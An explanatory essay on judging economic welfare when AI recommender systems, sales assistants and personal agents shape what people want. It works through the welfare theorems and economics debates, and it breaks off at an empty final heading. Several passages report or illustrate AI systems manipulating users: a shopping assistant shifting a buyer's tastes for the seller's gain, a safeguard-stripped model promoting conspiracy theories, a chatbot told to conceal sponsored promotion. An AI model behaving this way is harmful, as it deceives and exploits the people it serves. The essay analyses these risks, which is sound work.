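# Judging welfare when AI shapes what people want

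## What the welfare theorems say and what they assume about preferences

Welfare economics is the study of whether an economic arrangement is good for the people who live under it. Economists usually judge this by what those people want. If a change gives someone more of what they prefer, economists count that person as better off, without asking whether they ought to want it or how they came to want it. The field's two central results, the fundamental theorems of welfare economics, connect competitive markets with a minimal standard for a good outcome.

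Both theorems take preferences as given, just as they take the amount of farmland as given. AI systems now help to form preferences in at least three ways. Recommender systems select and rank what each user sees, usually by predicted engagement, and so affect which songs, products and political arguments a person comes across. Sellers use AI to fit the product, the price and the wording of an offer to what they know about one customer. Chatbots answer a person's questions and sometimes argue with them about what to buy or believe. Economists call preferences endogenous when the system being judged has partly produced them. The problem this causes is easiest to locate by going through the theorems and their proof.

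### The basic terms

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, such as Ana's preference for bread over cheese. Economists normally assume that a person can compare any two options, either preferring one or ranking them equally. They also assume that these comparisons are consistent, so that someone who prefers bread to cheese and cheese to olives also prefers bread to olives. Under these assumptions, a person's preferences form a single ranked list of everything they could have.

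Utility is a number attached to each item on that list, higher for items higher up. Bread might get 2 and cheese 1, or bread 200 and cheese 1; only the order matters. Earlier economists had used the word to mean an amount of pleasure. Vilfredo Pareto argued in 1909 that nobody could measure pleasure accurately and that social scientists should use only rankings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits that argument with making preference, in place of pleasure, a fundamental notion of the social sciences.

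An outcome is Pareto efficient when nobody can become better off, by their own preferences, without somebody else becoming worse off. If Ana has only bread, Ben has only cheese, and each would like some of what the other has, the outcome is inefficient because a swap would make them both better off. Once no such swap remains, the outcome is efficient, even if it is very unequal. If Ben owns everything, for example, the outcome is still efficient because giving Ana anything would make Ben worse off.

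A competitive equilibrium is a set of prices and purchases at which everyone takes the prices as given, each person buys the best bundle they can afford, each firm makes as much profit as it can, and supply matches demand for every good. For example, if the equilibrium price of bread is €1 a loaf, bakers sell all the bread they baked and everyone willing to pay €1 for a loaf gets one.

Consumer sovereignty is the principle that people's own choices, and not a planner's view, decide what counts as good for them. If readers buy thrillers, then more thrillers is an improvement, even if a culture ministry disapproves. The economist Kenneth Arrow's *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950) formalized the idea. It set five conditions for rules that turn individual rankings into a ranking for society, two of which bear on consumer sovereignty. The first is that the rule must not fix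 the social ranking of any two options in advance, regardless of what people want. The second is that if an option rises or holds its place in everyone's ranking while nothing else changes, it cannot lose a comparison it previously won. Arrow wrote that together these two conditions correspond to the usual concept of consumers' sovereignty. The second condition applies whatever made people like an option more, whether it was a good education or a good advertising campaign.

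### The two theorems

*GE Analysis* (2025), a set of university lecture slides, states the first welfare theorem in plain words. The market outcome is Pareto efficient if every relevant good trades in a market at publicly known prices and households and firms take those prices as given. The theorem also requires that people know what they are buying and do not impose costs on one another outside the market, as a smoky factory does. They must never be fully satisfied, in the sense that close to any bundle there is another they would like slightly better.

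In 1986 Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz showed that when information is imperfect or markets are missing, competitive equilibria are generally inefficient, and that a government with no better information than anyone else could still find changes that help some people and hurt none. So the first welfare theorem doesn't cover a buyer whom a seller has misled about how long a product lasts, but it does cover one who has simply come to like the product more.

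The second theorem is the converse: any Pareto efficient outcome can arise as a competitive equilibrium if someone first redistributes wealth suitably. It needs stronger conditions than the first theorem. People must like mixtures of goods at least as well as extremes, and production must not get cheaper per unit as it grows. The redistribution must also use lump sums, which do not depend on anything the recipient does, and governments rarely know enough about individuals to set them. Mark Blaug, a historian of economics, called the theorem a fairy tale for applied purposes. It remains useful conceptually because it separates the question of who should have how much, which politics can settle, from the question of how to avoid waste, which can be left to markets.

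Neither result implies that an efficient outcome is a good one. Arrow insisted that efficiency alone cannot guide policy, and gave the example of a tax on a single commodity. Under the usual assumptions, abolishing the tax and compensating the losers could leave everyone better off. But many compensation schemes would do that, and efficiency gives no reason to choose one over another. He also saw no reason for society to consider only changes that injure nobody, unless "the status quo is to be sanctified on ethical grounds".

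### The proof, and where preferences enter it

Pareto's mathematical argument for the first theorem ran to 32 pages. The modern proof is short and follows a style that goes back to Arrow and Gerard Debreu in the early 1950s.

Ana and Ben are the only people in an economy with no production. Each week Ana starts with ten loaves and Ben with ten cheeses, and each likes to split their spending evenly between the two goods. If a loaf and a cheese each cost €1, Ana's loaves are worth €10, so she sells five and buys five cheeses. Ben does the reverse. Both finish with five of each, and nothing is left over. Could any other division of the same goods please one without hurting the other?

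1. Any bundle that Ana strictly prefers to her own costs more than €10. If it cost €10 or less, she could have bought it, and would have.
2. Any bundle that Ana likes just as well as her own costs at least €10. Suppose one cost €9. Since she is never fully satisfied, some bundle very close to it would be better still and would also cost less than €10, and she would have bought that one. The same two steps hold for Ben.
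3. A Pareto improvement gives at least one of them a strictly preferred bundle and the other a bundle at least as good. The two new bundles together must therefore cost more than €20.
4. Ten loaves and ten cheeses at €1 each are worth exactly €20, however Ana and Ben divide them. The improvement would cost more than everything the economy has, so it cannot exist.

In symbols, let $p$ stand for the prices, $w_i$ for the wealth of person $i$, and $x_i'$ for the bundle that person would get under the supposed improvement. The first three steps give

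$$\sum_i p \cdot x_i' > \sum_i w_i,$$

and the right-hand side is the market value of all the economy's resources. Firms add one line to the argument: they have already chosen the production plans that are worth most at these prices, so no other plan would yield goods valuable enough to cover the bill.

Preferences enter the argument only in steps 1 and 2, where the economist uses a single list of Ana's preferences both to explain what she bought and to rank the bundles she did not buy. The argument works only if the list is the same when Ana chooses and when the economist ranks the bundles, but it does not depend on where the list came from. *Valuation equilibrium and Pareto optimum* (Debreu, 2013; first published in 1954) sets the problem up this way, taking technology, resources, and individual needs and tastes as given.

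In a version of the example with one change, Ben's cheese business runs an AI shopping assistant. After some weeks of talking to it, Ana likes cheese more and now wants to spend three quarters of her money on it. Starting from the same ten loaves and ten cheeses, the market settles with bread at €1 and cheese at €1.50. Ana spends €7.50 on five cheeses and keeps two and a half loaves. Ben ends up with the other five cheeses and seven and a half loaves.

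This outcome is also Pareto efficient, by the same four steps, even though Ana has half as much bread as before and no more cheese, which is a loss by both her old list and her new one. Going back to five of each would take bread from Ben, so it would not be a Pareto improvement. The example is deliberately stark, and a new taste doesn't always hurt the person who acquires it. If Ana had instead grown fonder of bread to the same degree, she would have ended up with seven and a half loaves and five cheeses. That outcome is efficient by the theorem too, because the theorem doesn't rank changes from one list to another as better or worse.

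### Why economists held preferences fixed

The fixed-preference assumption is that what people want does not depend on the economic arrangement being judged. It is hard to believe as a description of people, though economists had reasons for making it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects the evidence against the assumption, including studies of habit, imitation and parental influence, and the fact that most people remember wanting different things when they were younger.

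One reason is political. Arrow argued that ranking outcomes without regard to what individuals want assumes an objective social good that exists apart from their desires. Philosophers once claimed to find that good by inquiry, and their claim served to justify rule by a secular or religious elite, though Arrow added that the connection is not a necessary one. An economist who takes wants as given can assess a tax or a merger without deciding whether opera is better than football. Albert and Hahnel criticise the standard approach in *A Quiet Revolution in Welfare Economics*, but they fairly state its best defence as a challenge: if individuals are not the best judges of their own needs, who is? This defence does not require that people judge well, only that nobody else judges better. It is weakest where someone else has already influenced their judgment, the point on which John Kenneth Galbraith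 and Friedrich Hayek clashed over advertising.

Philosophers in the tradition of David Hume give another reason. They hold that a want that rests on no other want cannot be mistaken in the way a belief can. In their view, a critic can show only that someone's preferences are inconsistent or depend on a false belief. Opponents reply that people often criticise their own wants. For example, a smoker may prefer not to want cigarettes.

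The scientific reason for assuming stable preferences came from George Stigler and Gary Becker, who argued in 1977 that addiction, habit, fashion and the effects of marketing are all compatible with them. On their account, the prices, incomes and information that people face change, but their preferences don't. This approach is attractive because a theory is hard to test if every failure can be blamed on a change of taste. As a result, economists largely stopped discussing preference change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy casts doubt on how broadly the argument applies. In the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's 1977 model, for instance, learning a fact changes how a person ranks their options but not how they rank fully described possible worlds. That model fits someone who gives up fluoride toothpaste after ceasing to believe that fluoride prevents cavities, but not someone who has simply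 grown tired of a brand of mustard.

The political reason can survive the failure of the scientific one. A person may accept that tastes change and still refuse to let officials rank them. But the first theorem needs more than that refusal, because it needs one list, and someone who declines to rank lists has no obvious way to choose between Ana's list before the shopping assistant and her list after it. (Carl Christian von Weizsäcker's theorem, on when accepted improvements avoid going in a circle, is an attempt to manage without choosing.)

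### Three things people mean by "preference"

Economists use the word "preference" for what a person chooses, what they value, and what is good for them. These can differ even in ordinary cases.

In 1938, Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice alone, without reference to mental states. Most economists have not followed him that far, and an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests why. Erna, a polite dinner guest, declines the last apple in the fruit basket and takes nothing. If there had also been an orange, she would have taken the apple. Her choice between an apple and nothing depends on what else is in the basket, though she seems to like apples just as much in both cases.

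A person's values form a mental ranking that covers everything they care about, including matters far from their own consumption. Arrow distinguished tastes, which concern a person's own consumption, from values, which also include that person's standards of fairness and the like. He noted that markets take only tastes into account. He admitted that there is no sharp line between the two, since enjoying a neighbour's well-kept lawn is not so different from enjoying one's own.

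What is good for a person can differ from what they choose or value. A donor who gives up a holiday to pay for famine relief chooses and values the gift but may be worse off for it. Because people also choose for reasons other than their own welfare, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that preference cannot be strongly tied to both choice and welfare.

Many philosophers respond by counting only refined preferences, those a person would have with full information, in a calm mood and without errors of reasoning. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, defends theories on which welfare consists in the satisfaction of informed preferences. A rival view that Fumagalli describes treats preferences as evidence of welfare. If people aim at their own benefit and are good judges of it, their preferences reliably indicate what is good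 for them. The two views differ in how they handle damaged judgment. On the evidential view, the person's preferences become a worse guide to what is good for them, while a defender of informed preferences has to ask what the person would want if their judgment were sound.

The first theorem draws on all three meanings. In Step 1 of the proof, we infer from Ana's choice that she ranked nothing affordable higher. Her ranking is a matter of what she values, and the conclusion that nobody can become "better off" is about what is good for her. Switching between these meanings is harmless while they agree, but an AI system can separate them. A reordered feed may change what someone taps on without changing what they value, and a long conversation with a chatbot may change what they value without making what they now value any better for them.

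## What efficiency shows when AI helped form the preferences

The bread and cheese example had two efficient outcomes and no way to rank them. A smaller example with values in euros shows how much the two judgments can differ.

Ana owns a book and Ben owns a subscription to a social media feed. How much a person values something here means the most they would pay for it. Ana values the book at €10 and the feed at €6, while Ben values the book at €6 and the feed at €10. Each has the item they prefer, so no trade would help. Then the feed's AI influences Ana through a free preview, and after some weeks she values the book at €8 and the feed at €14. She would now pay up to €6 to swap, and Ben would accept anything above €4. They swap, and she pays him €5.

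| | Ana | Ben | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| By Ana's new values | 14 − 8 − 5 = +1 | 6 + 5 − 10 = +1 | +2 |
| By Ana's old values | 6 − 10 − 5 = −9 | 6 + 5 − 10 = +1 | −8 |

The first welfare theorem holds for each row, so it gives no reason to favour one over the other. The swap fixed a wasteful starting position if we judge by the new values, but it made an efficient one wasteful if we judge by the old values. By the old values, swapping back without a refund would make Ana and Ben each €4 better off.

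Efficiency by the new values is still relevant. If a regulator arrives after the shift and can't reverse it, banning the swap would cost Ana and Ben €1 each by their new values. But efficiency doesn't show whether the shift and the swap together made anyone better off. The feed company, for example, can't use Ana's willingness to pay to show that it made her better off.

The shift can also be profitable. If Ben ran the feed's AI and bargained hard, he could get nearly €6 from Ana, a gain of nearly €2, so he would be willing to spend nearly €2 on changing her values.

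### Galbraith and Hayek on wants that sellers create

Economists argued about this long before AI, in debates over advertising. In *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society*, Galbraith (1958) attacked the idea that a rich country needs ever more output because its people still want more. "One cannot defend production as satisfying wants if that production creates the wants," he wrote. He compared anyone who defends production this way to an onlooker applauding a squirrel for keeping up with a wheel that the squirrel itself is turning. He argued that production creates wants passively, when people see what their neighbours have, and actively, through advertising, and he called this the dependence effect.

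Galbraith allowed that a society could have good reason to satisfy even frivolous wants, provided that the process of satisfying them had not created them. Econlib, an online economics library, points out that his book was not an attack on showy consumption, though many readers took it for one. His formal conclusion was only that economists can no longer assume that welfare is greater at a higher level of production, since it may be the same.

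He went further and claimed that wants which advertising can create are not very urgent, because a hungry man needs nobody to tell him about food. One of his own examples counts against this. A humanitarian collects money for more hospital beds and ignores the town doctor, who is knocking down pedestrians with his car to keep the beds full. The pedestrians need those beds as urgently as other patients do. The example does support the claim about production, since the doctor deserves no credit for meeting demand he created. In the same way, Ana's wish for the feed may be strong and sincere without counting in favour of the company that produced it.

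Hayek (1961), in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*, replied that nearly all wants come from other people, and that probably only the wants for food, shelter and sex are innate. People didn't want novels until novels existed, and schools try to give children a taste for literature, even employing writers to do it. If a want counted for little because the process that satisfies it also created it, literature would be worth little too.

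This is a good answer to anyone who dismisses wants because of where they came from, and it holds just as well when they came from AI. If a chatbot introduces someone to Jane Austen, the resulting taste is no worse than one acquired from a teacher. But the argument shows only that a learned want can be worth satisfying. It doesn't settle whether a seller may cite the want as proof of having done good.

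Hayek also made the factual argument that producers as a group shape the environment in which people learn what they want, but no single producer can deliberately determine what particular consumers want. He said that rival producers are trying to influence the same consumers, and that even a consumer under pressure from only one producer would soon be influenced more by other people's example. He conceded that if a producer could determine wants deliberately, Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity".

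The billboards and magazines of 1961 showed everyone the same advertisements, and the advertiser rarely learned what any one reader did next. A feed lets one party target a particular person and measure their reaction. Slides from the ACM Europe Digital Humanism Summer School (2026) describe the usual process. For every candidate item, the system estimates how likely the user is to click, like, comment or watch to the end, combines the estimates into a score, and shows the items that score highest. The user's reaction then becomes data for later predictions, though it may or may not reflect a lasting change in what the person wants.

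The protections Hayek relied on still exist in weaker form. Ana has friends, and other companies compete for her attention. But a feed selects which of her friends' examples she sees. Rival feeds' efforts to win her from one another may cancel out, but they all gain if she comes to prefer scrolling to reading. "Determine" is also a very demanding standard, because a company with a million users can profit from influencing one in twenty of them without determining what anyone wants. Hayek's factual argument now depends on how much AI systems actually influence people, which is an empirical question.

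### Redescribing new tastes as new prices

If basic tastes stay constant, as *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (Stigler and Becker, 1977) maintains, the problem may not arise. In the paper's account, people ultimately want "commodities" such as music appreciation or social distinction, which households produce for themselves from market goods, time and skill. Someone who listens to a lot of music gets better at enjoying it. Each unit of appreciation then takes less time and fewer goods to produce, so the person consumes more of it, even though their taste for it hasn't changed. Heroin has the opposite effect, because past use makes euphoria harder to produce. If the user's demand for euphoria falls only a little as a result, heroin use rises while euphoria falls.

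They treated advertising in a similar way, "in direct opposition" to Galbraith. Leaving out education and other influences, the cost to a household of one unit of a commodity is

$$\pi = \frac{p}{g(A)},$$

where $p$ is the price of the product and $g(A)$ is how much of the commodity the household believes one unit of the product yields, given the amount of advertising $A$. Suppose a feed costs €12 a month and Ana thinks it will give her four good evenings. Each evening costs her €3. If advertising convinces her that it will give her six, the cost drops to €2 and she is more likely to subscribe, with no change in how much she likes a good evening.

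If this is right, Ana has had the same basic wants throughout, and we may be able to judge the whole episode. Suppose the preview made her better at enjoying the feed and somewhat worse at enjoying books, and a euro matters to her as much as before. She began with a book worth €10 to her and ended with a feed worth €14, less the €5 she paid. She has lost €1 and Ben has gained €1. The swap was good for her once her skills had changed, but she lost more from the change in skills than she gained from the swap.

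Now suppose the preview misled her, and the feed gives her only €6 worth of enjoyment while the book would still have given her €10. Then she has lost €9. Stigler and Becker's equation describes this case equally well, because they hold that advertising lowers the price the household perceives, "correctly or incorrectly". That is enough to explain why she bought the feed, but it leaves out whether the preview misled her, which matters most for judging whether the purchase was good for her.

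It is also possible that Ana's basic wants changed. Stigler and Becker said that their thesis permits no direct proof and asked economists to adopt it if it explained more behaviour than the alternative. It may well do so, but an analyst can explain almost any new habit by assuming a hidden stock of skill, and success at predicting purchases is weak evidence that Ana's €10 and her later €14 measure the same kind of benefit.

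Albert and Hahnel also keep a single standard, in a different way. They let preferences change but assume that people know how today's choices will change their later wants, and that each person judges a whole life by one measure. The economist Herbert Gintis had argued that the first welfare theorem fails once preferences are endogenous. Albert and Hahnel conclude that endogenous preferences undermine the fundamental theorems less than he thought, but that a match between supply and desire is no longer evidence that the economy responded to what people wanted. For example, people who expect wine to become expensive and beer cheap have reason to cultivate a taste for beer. If shops later stock the beer everyone wants, people may have fitted their tastes to the expected prices. Albert and Hahnel's result concerns people who shape their own tastes with full foresight, a more favourable case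 than Ana's.

### Perrier's restated theorems

Two 2026 papers by Elija Perrier, both titled *Post-AGI Economies*, build AI's influence on preferences into the theorems. They concern economies after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the mental work people are now paid for. In both, a person's welfare depends on rights that protect their autonomy as well as on goods. The first paper restates the first theorem and gives seven conditions that together guarantee efficiency. The second restates the second theorem and gives seven conditions that must hold for the standard method of reaching a chosen efficient outcome, through prices, transfers and rights, to be reliable.

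| Subject | First theorem | Second theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Whose welfare counts | Settled before trade begins | Fixed, or set by a rule that gives the same answer in every relevant setting |
| Rights | Every right that matters to welfare has a price, an assigned holder or legal protection | The same, without the price, for rights that no amount of goods can replace |
| Influence on preferences | Nobody can manipulate another's autonomy, beliefs or preference formation without compensation or governance | No unpriced manipulation that upsets the plan between the transfers and the trading |
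| AI acting for a person | It pursues that person's welfare, or a charge for the gap leads it to choices the person would make | No separate condition |
| Verification | Every exchange has priced quality, origin, liability and alignment | Officials can tell compliance from imitation |
| AI with several sets of preferences | No separate condition | A stable rule picks the set that counts |
| AI that rewrites or copies itself | No separate condition | Such changes are irrelevant, priced or governed |
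| Market behaviour | Everyone takes prices as given and picks the best they can afford | No separate condition |
| Technical condition | People are never fully satisfied | Prices exist that can support the outcome |

The familiar proof of efficiency still works when the first paper's conditions hold. If the condition on manipulation fails, the outcome may still be efficient, but the theorem no longer guarantees it. Perrier gives the example of a firm that sells a cheap service while using technology to alter its customers' preferences. The market for the service may clear even though customers are made worse off in a way that has no price.

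Perrier treats this as an externality, like smoke from a factory, and proposes the standard remedy of a corrective price that reflects the effect on the person exposed to it. This works for smoke because the neighbours dislike it equally before and after the factory opens. Such a price is much harder to set for the feed company. By Ana's old values, the shift led to a loss of €9. By her new values, she gained €1 from the resulting swap, so the company might ask for a subsidy. The formula requires a measure of Ana's welfare, which is what is in dispute. Perrier writes that satisfying an induced preference is not equivalent in welfare to satisfying a self-formed one, but this is a premise of the model, and it leaves open how much less the induced preference should count.

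"Governance" has a similar gap. The theorem compares only outcomes under the same institutions, and Perrier notes that an outcome that is efficient under one set of institutions may be worse than an outcome available under another. Rules that are too permissive could therefore formally meet the condition.

The second paper uses the older preferences because of timing. The government announces prices, transfers and rights, then makes the transfers, and then people trade. Suppose it plans for Ana to keep the book and Ben the feed. If the AI changes Ana's values after the transfers, she swaps, and the plan fails. Perrier bases the plan on preferences from before the manipulation. But if the AI had changed Ana's values a week before the announcement, the plan would have been based on her altered preferences.

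The paper also exempts "benign" changes. A change is benign if it comes from a person's own "admissible learning" or from public information, or if it leaves the person with nothing affordable that they would prefer to what the plan gives them. A change can meet the last condition even if an AI caused it by persuading people to be content with whatever they have been allotted. Perrier uses "benign" in the technical sense that the plan still works, which is not a judgment about welfare.

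The rule for an AI with several sets of preferences comes closest to the problem of Ana's two lists. Perrier calls it a welfare selector and requires that it be stable and depend on facts the public can check. The paper applies it only to AI systems, and leaves institutions to say which preferences it should select. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, makes a related point about both theorems, that someone has to settle what counts as value before asking whether a market can deliver it. So Perrier's conditions are useful for finding where an argument from markets to welfare breaks down, but they assume an answer to the question of which preferences have authority. (Rules for choosing between old and new preferences need arguments of their own.)

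### Why "satisfying preferences" does not yet justify recommender systems

Companies that run recommender systems usually judge what is good for users by how they behave. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) describes the dominant way to evaluate these systems, which is to score them by clicks and similar measures and treat those measures as the truth about whether users are satisfied.

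In *Like It or Not*, Khosrowi and Beck (2026) examine the justification for this practice. Researchers commonly describe a recommender system as estimating what users prefer and then recommending items that are good for them. This is a claim about welfare, judged by preference satisfaction. Khosrowi and Beck call the justification "severely undertheorized and defective" because the field has no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare are related, and relies on older economic theories that decades of work in philosophy and the behavioural sciences have contradicted. They doubt that recommender systems have real information about the preferences that matter for welfare.

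The justification needs two steps, from what Ana clicks on to what she prefers, and from what she prefers to what is good for her. The first can fail when she clicks out of habit or irritation. The second can fail even if the system measures her preferences perfectly, as it would if it had produced them. A system that recommended the feed over the book would have been wrong about Ana's preference before the preview, but the same recommendation matches her preference afterwards. An accuracy test run after the preview would therefore give a perfect score both to a system that discovered her taste and to one that created it. Khosrowi and Beck discuss self-fulfilling predictions of this kind and propose a research programme across several disciplines as a remedy. Their criticism doesn't show that recommendations harm people. A system that finds someone a song they go on to love has probably done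 them good, but its developers need more evidence than a click, or even a correctly measured preference, to establish that.

### When every user has an agent

A more ambitious claim is that AI agents, each working for one person, will together produce a good outcome for everyone. *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, by Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, makes a strong version of this claim. The economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining were cheap, a polluter and a neighbour could settle their conflict privately. Krier expects personal agents to make bargaining cheap enough for such deals to happen constantly. The agent of a family whose child has asthma could charge diesel trucks for using the street, and each truck's agent would either pay or choose another route. Krier leaves it to politics to decide who starts with which rights, and to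 the state to handle catastrophic risks.

Parts of this can go wrong even if nobody's preferences change. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that an agent with an imperfect picture of its user may buy the wrong things, and that such mistakes can also distort prices. The price distortion disappears in large markets if the agents' mistakes are independent and average out to zero, but not if agents systematically favour certain marketplaces or a third party manipulates them. Agents may also coordinate badly. Paliskara and Namchittai (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested five frontier models in 77 scenarios where users shared something like a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. In all four types of setting, groups did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Substantial gaps remained when the separate agents could communicate.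 These scenarios are about sharing, though, and a market with prices might do better.

Suppose that better agents overcome all this. Perrier derives a limit on what a user can lose through an agent that pursues a slightly wrong goal. If $W$ is the user's welfare and $U$ is the agent's goal, both on the same scale, then among the options the user can afford

$$W(\text{best option}) - W(\text{option chosen}) \le 2 \max |U - W|.$$

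An agent that misjudges every option by at most €1 can cost its user at most €2, by overrating a bad option and underrating the best one. This is reassuring if $W$ does not change. But suppose Ana's agent values the feed at €14 on her behalf while she values it at €6. The €8 gap can close either because the agent learns what she wants or because she comes to want what the agent assumed.

Advocates of agents tend to describe the first kind of adjustment. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research funder ARIA, imagines agents as faithful representatives "continuously aligning to our preferences". Yet Horton, Shahidi and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity*, put "forming preferences" first among the tasks a consumer performs in using a market, and they expect AI to make such tasks cheaper. An agent that helps a consumer form preferences influences what it is supposed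 to represent.

Krier relies on competition to discipline bad agents. He expects switching to be so easy that users will quickly identify "parasitic" ones and leave. Competition should work against an agent that overcharges or ignores instructions, but it works less well against one that has changed what its user wants, because the user will judge the agent by the new wants. Ana's agent and Ben's could negotiate the swap flawlessly, and both owners would be satisfied. Ana would have a reason to complain only if she remembered what she used to want, or found out that the preview had misled her about the feed.

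## Telling a changed belief from a changed taste

Ana's two possible complaints about the feed need different evidence. She can check whether the preview misled her by comparing what she expected with what the feed gives her. But if the preview made her fonder of scrolling, no fact about the feed can show that her new fondness is mistaken.

A belief change alters what a person thinks is true, such as how long a product lasts. A taste change alters how much they value an outcome whose facts they already know. Anyone judging an AI-shaped outcome should first work out which change happened, because a false belief can settle the case. A misled person who learned the truth would reject the outcome by the tastes they had all along, so there is no need to argue over which wants should count.

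### How both lead to the same purchase

Economists usually model choice under uncertainty as a sum. For each way an option could turn out, the person multiplies the probability they give it by the value they place on it, then adds up the results:

$$V = \sum_s p(s)\,u(s).$$

A person picks the option with the highest total $\sum_s p(s)u(s)$, where $p(s)$ is the probability they assign to outcome $s$ and $u(s)$ is its value to them. A change in belief alters $p$ and a change in taste alters $u$, and either can change the choice.

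Suppose a pair of shoes is worth €60 to a buyer if it lasts and €20 if it soon falls apart. A buyer who thinks it has a 0.5 chance of lasting will pay up to €40. If a shopping assistant persuades them that the chance is 0.9, they will pay up to €56. They will also pay up to €56 if they still think the chance is 0.5 but have come to like the style enough to value the pair at €16 more, whether or not it lasts. At a price of €50, either change would lead them to buy.

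| What the assistant did | Believed chance | True chance | Gain by old tastes | Gain by new tastes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misled the buyer | 0.9 | 0.5 | 40 − 50 = −10 | Tastes unchanged |
| Informed the buyer | 0.9 | 0.9 | 56 − 50 = +6 | Tastes unchanged |
| Changed the buyer's taste | 0.5 | 0.5 | 40 − 50 = −10 | 56 − 50 = +6 |

These figures are averages. Half of the misled buyers get shoes that last and gain €10, while the other half lose €30, so a customer's satisfaction doesn't prove that the assistant was honest.

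The shop's records look the same in all three cases. *Measuring Expectations* (Manski, 2004) uses the ultimatum game to show how general this problem is. In the game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Proposers often offer half, which experimenters have taken as evidence of a taste for fairness. Manski worked out the best offer for six types of proposer, combining two sets of preferences (selfish, or caring equally about both players' payoffs) with three sets of beliefs about which offers would succeed. Four of the six types offer exactly half, and two of those four are selfish but think a lower offer is too risky.

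Economists have usually dealt with this by assuming that people's expectations are correct and using preferences to explain whatever those expectations don't. Manski finds the assumption implausible. In the shoe example, an analyst who relied on it would conclude that the misled buyer likes the shoes more, and would count a €10 loss as a €6 gain.

### Four tests and how they fail

The obvious way to tell the two apart is to ask people what they believe. Manski recommends asking for probabilities, as economic surveys have increasingly done since the early 1990s about things like job loss and future income. When asked how likely the shoes are to last, the misled buyer says 0.9 and the buyer with the new taste says 0.5. But people who have come to love a pair of shoes may exaggerate their durability to justify the purchase, which makes a change in taste look like a change in belief.

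When people bet on their beliefs, a careless answer can lose them money. The misled buyer would pay up to €9 for a ticket that pays €10 if the shoes last, and the other buyer only €5. These prices reflect their beliefs because €10 is worth about the same to them whether or not the shoes last. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas, 2022) describes a case where the value of money depends on the outcome. A woman puts the chance that her paralysed husband will recover at 10%, but money would mean more to her if he recovered and they could spend it together. She would therefore pay more for a bet on his recovery than her belief alone justifies.

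Tsakas's solution is to have her bet on something she has no stake in. Suppose the husband has an even chance of getting a new drug or a placebo in a trial. She bets on which he got, with one bet that applies if he recovers and another that applies if he doesn't. Given the state of his health, she doesn't care which he got, so these bets do reveal her beliefs. If they imply that the chance he got the placebo is 25% given recovery and 56.25% otherwise, she must believe he has a 10% chance of recovering without the drug. The method is ingenious, but it would be demanding to use for an everyday purchase such as shoes.

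Asking people about their beliefs can also change what they choose. Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, ran a six-month experiment with more than 1,000 users of MovieLens, a non-commercial film recommendation site. For each user, they randomly divided films the site could have recommended into three groups. They recommended the first group and asked for the user's beliefs about it, only asked about the second, and did neither for the third. Users watched about 3% of the films in the first group, about 1.4% in the second and 1.2% in the third. Asking therefore had a small effect of its own, which the researchers could subtract because they had measured it separately. Recommendations also moved users' expectations towards the site's predictions where users had been most unsure, so at least part of their influence worked through beliefs.

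Another test is to correct the belief and see whether the choice reverts. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had people discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a version of GPT-4o that had its safeguards removed. When the model argued for the theory, belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers then told participants that the AI had misled them and had them talk to an AI that rebutted the false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, ending below where it had started. This is encouraging, but the overshoot suggests that a correction can do more than restore the original belief. A buyer who returns the shoes after a correction may therefore be responding to new persuasion.

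The test can also err in the other direction. A false claim can keep influencing people's reasoning after it is retracted, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) cites reviews finding that even detailed corrections rarely eliminate this effect completely. A buyer who keeps the shoes may therefore have a new taste or still be influenced by the false claim. The assessor also has to know what to correct, which is hard when the persuasion is secret. In the book-shopping experiment in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), one version of the chatbot was instructed never to disclose that it was promoting sponsored titles.

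Some choices barely depend on the beliefs an assessor would think to correct. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models urge British adults to sign real petitions. In the second of two experiments, the conversations raised signing by 19.7 percentage points. Telling the model to supply facts about the issue was among the best ways to increase support for a petition, but the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures. Across conditions, the researchers found no correlation between the effect on support and the effect on signing, although with 15 conditions in one experiment and eight in the other, they could have missed a moderate one. The increase in signing came mostly from people who already supported the cause. They may have needed only prompting, without much change in their beliefs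 or tastes.

Letting the person try the product avoids arguments. A misled buyer will learn more from a month of wear than from any correction, while someone who simply likes the style will keep the shoes. But the soles may not wear out until after the return period ends. The trial may also create the taste it is meant to test for, as Ana's preview may have done by making her fonder of scrolling.

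Measuring again later shows whether a change lasts. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 American adults for advice on real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in another city when one's partner prefers to stay. Some first discussed a dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, instructed to help them think without recommending anything. Others read a fixed AI-written text about it. Those who chatted then put 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations more weight on personal goals relative to social ones than the readers did. On the next dilemma, without AI, the difference was close to zero.

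Yet Rahman and colleagues also cite an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which five-minute chats with a bot built to shift moral judgments had effects that lasted two weeks. False beliefs can last just as long, since a buyer may trust the shoes until they fall apart. Waiting can therefore distinguish a passing mood from a lasting change, but it does little to show whether a lasting change is one of belief or taste. Because the tests fail for different reasons, a case is stronger when several give the same result. Someone who gives realistic odds, keeps the shoes after seeing the durability figures and still likes them in the spring has probably acquired a taste.

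### What the person would choose if informed

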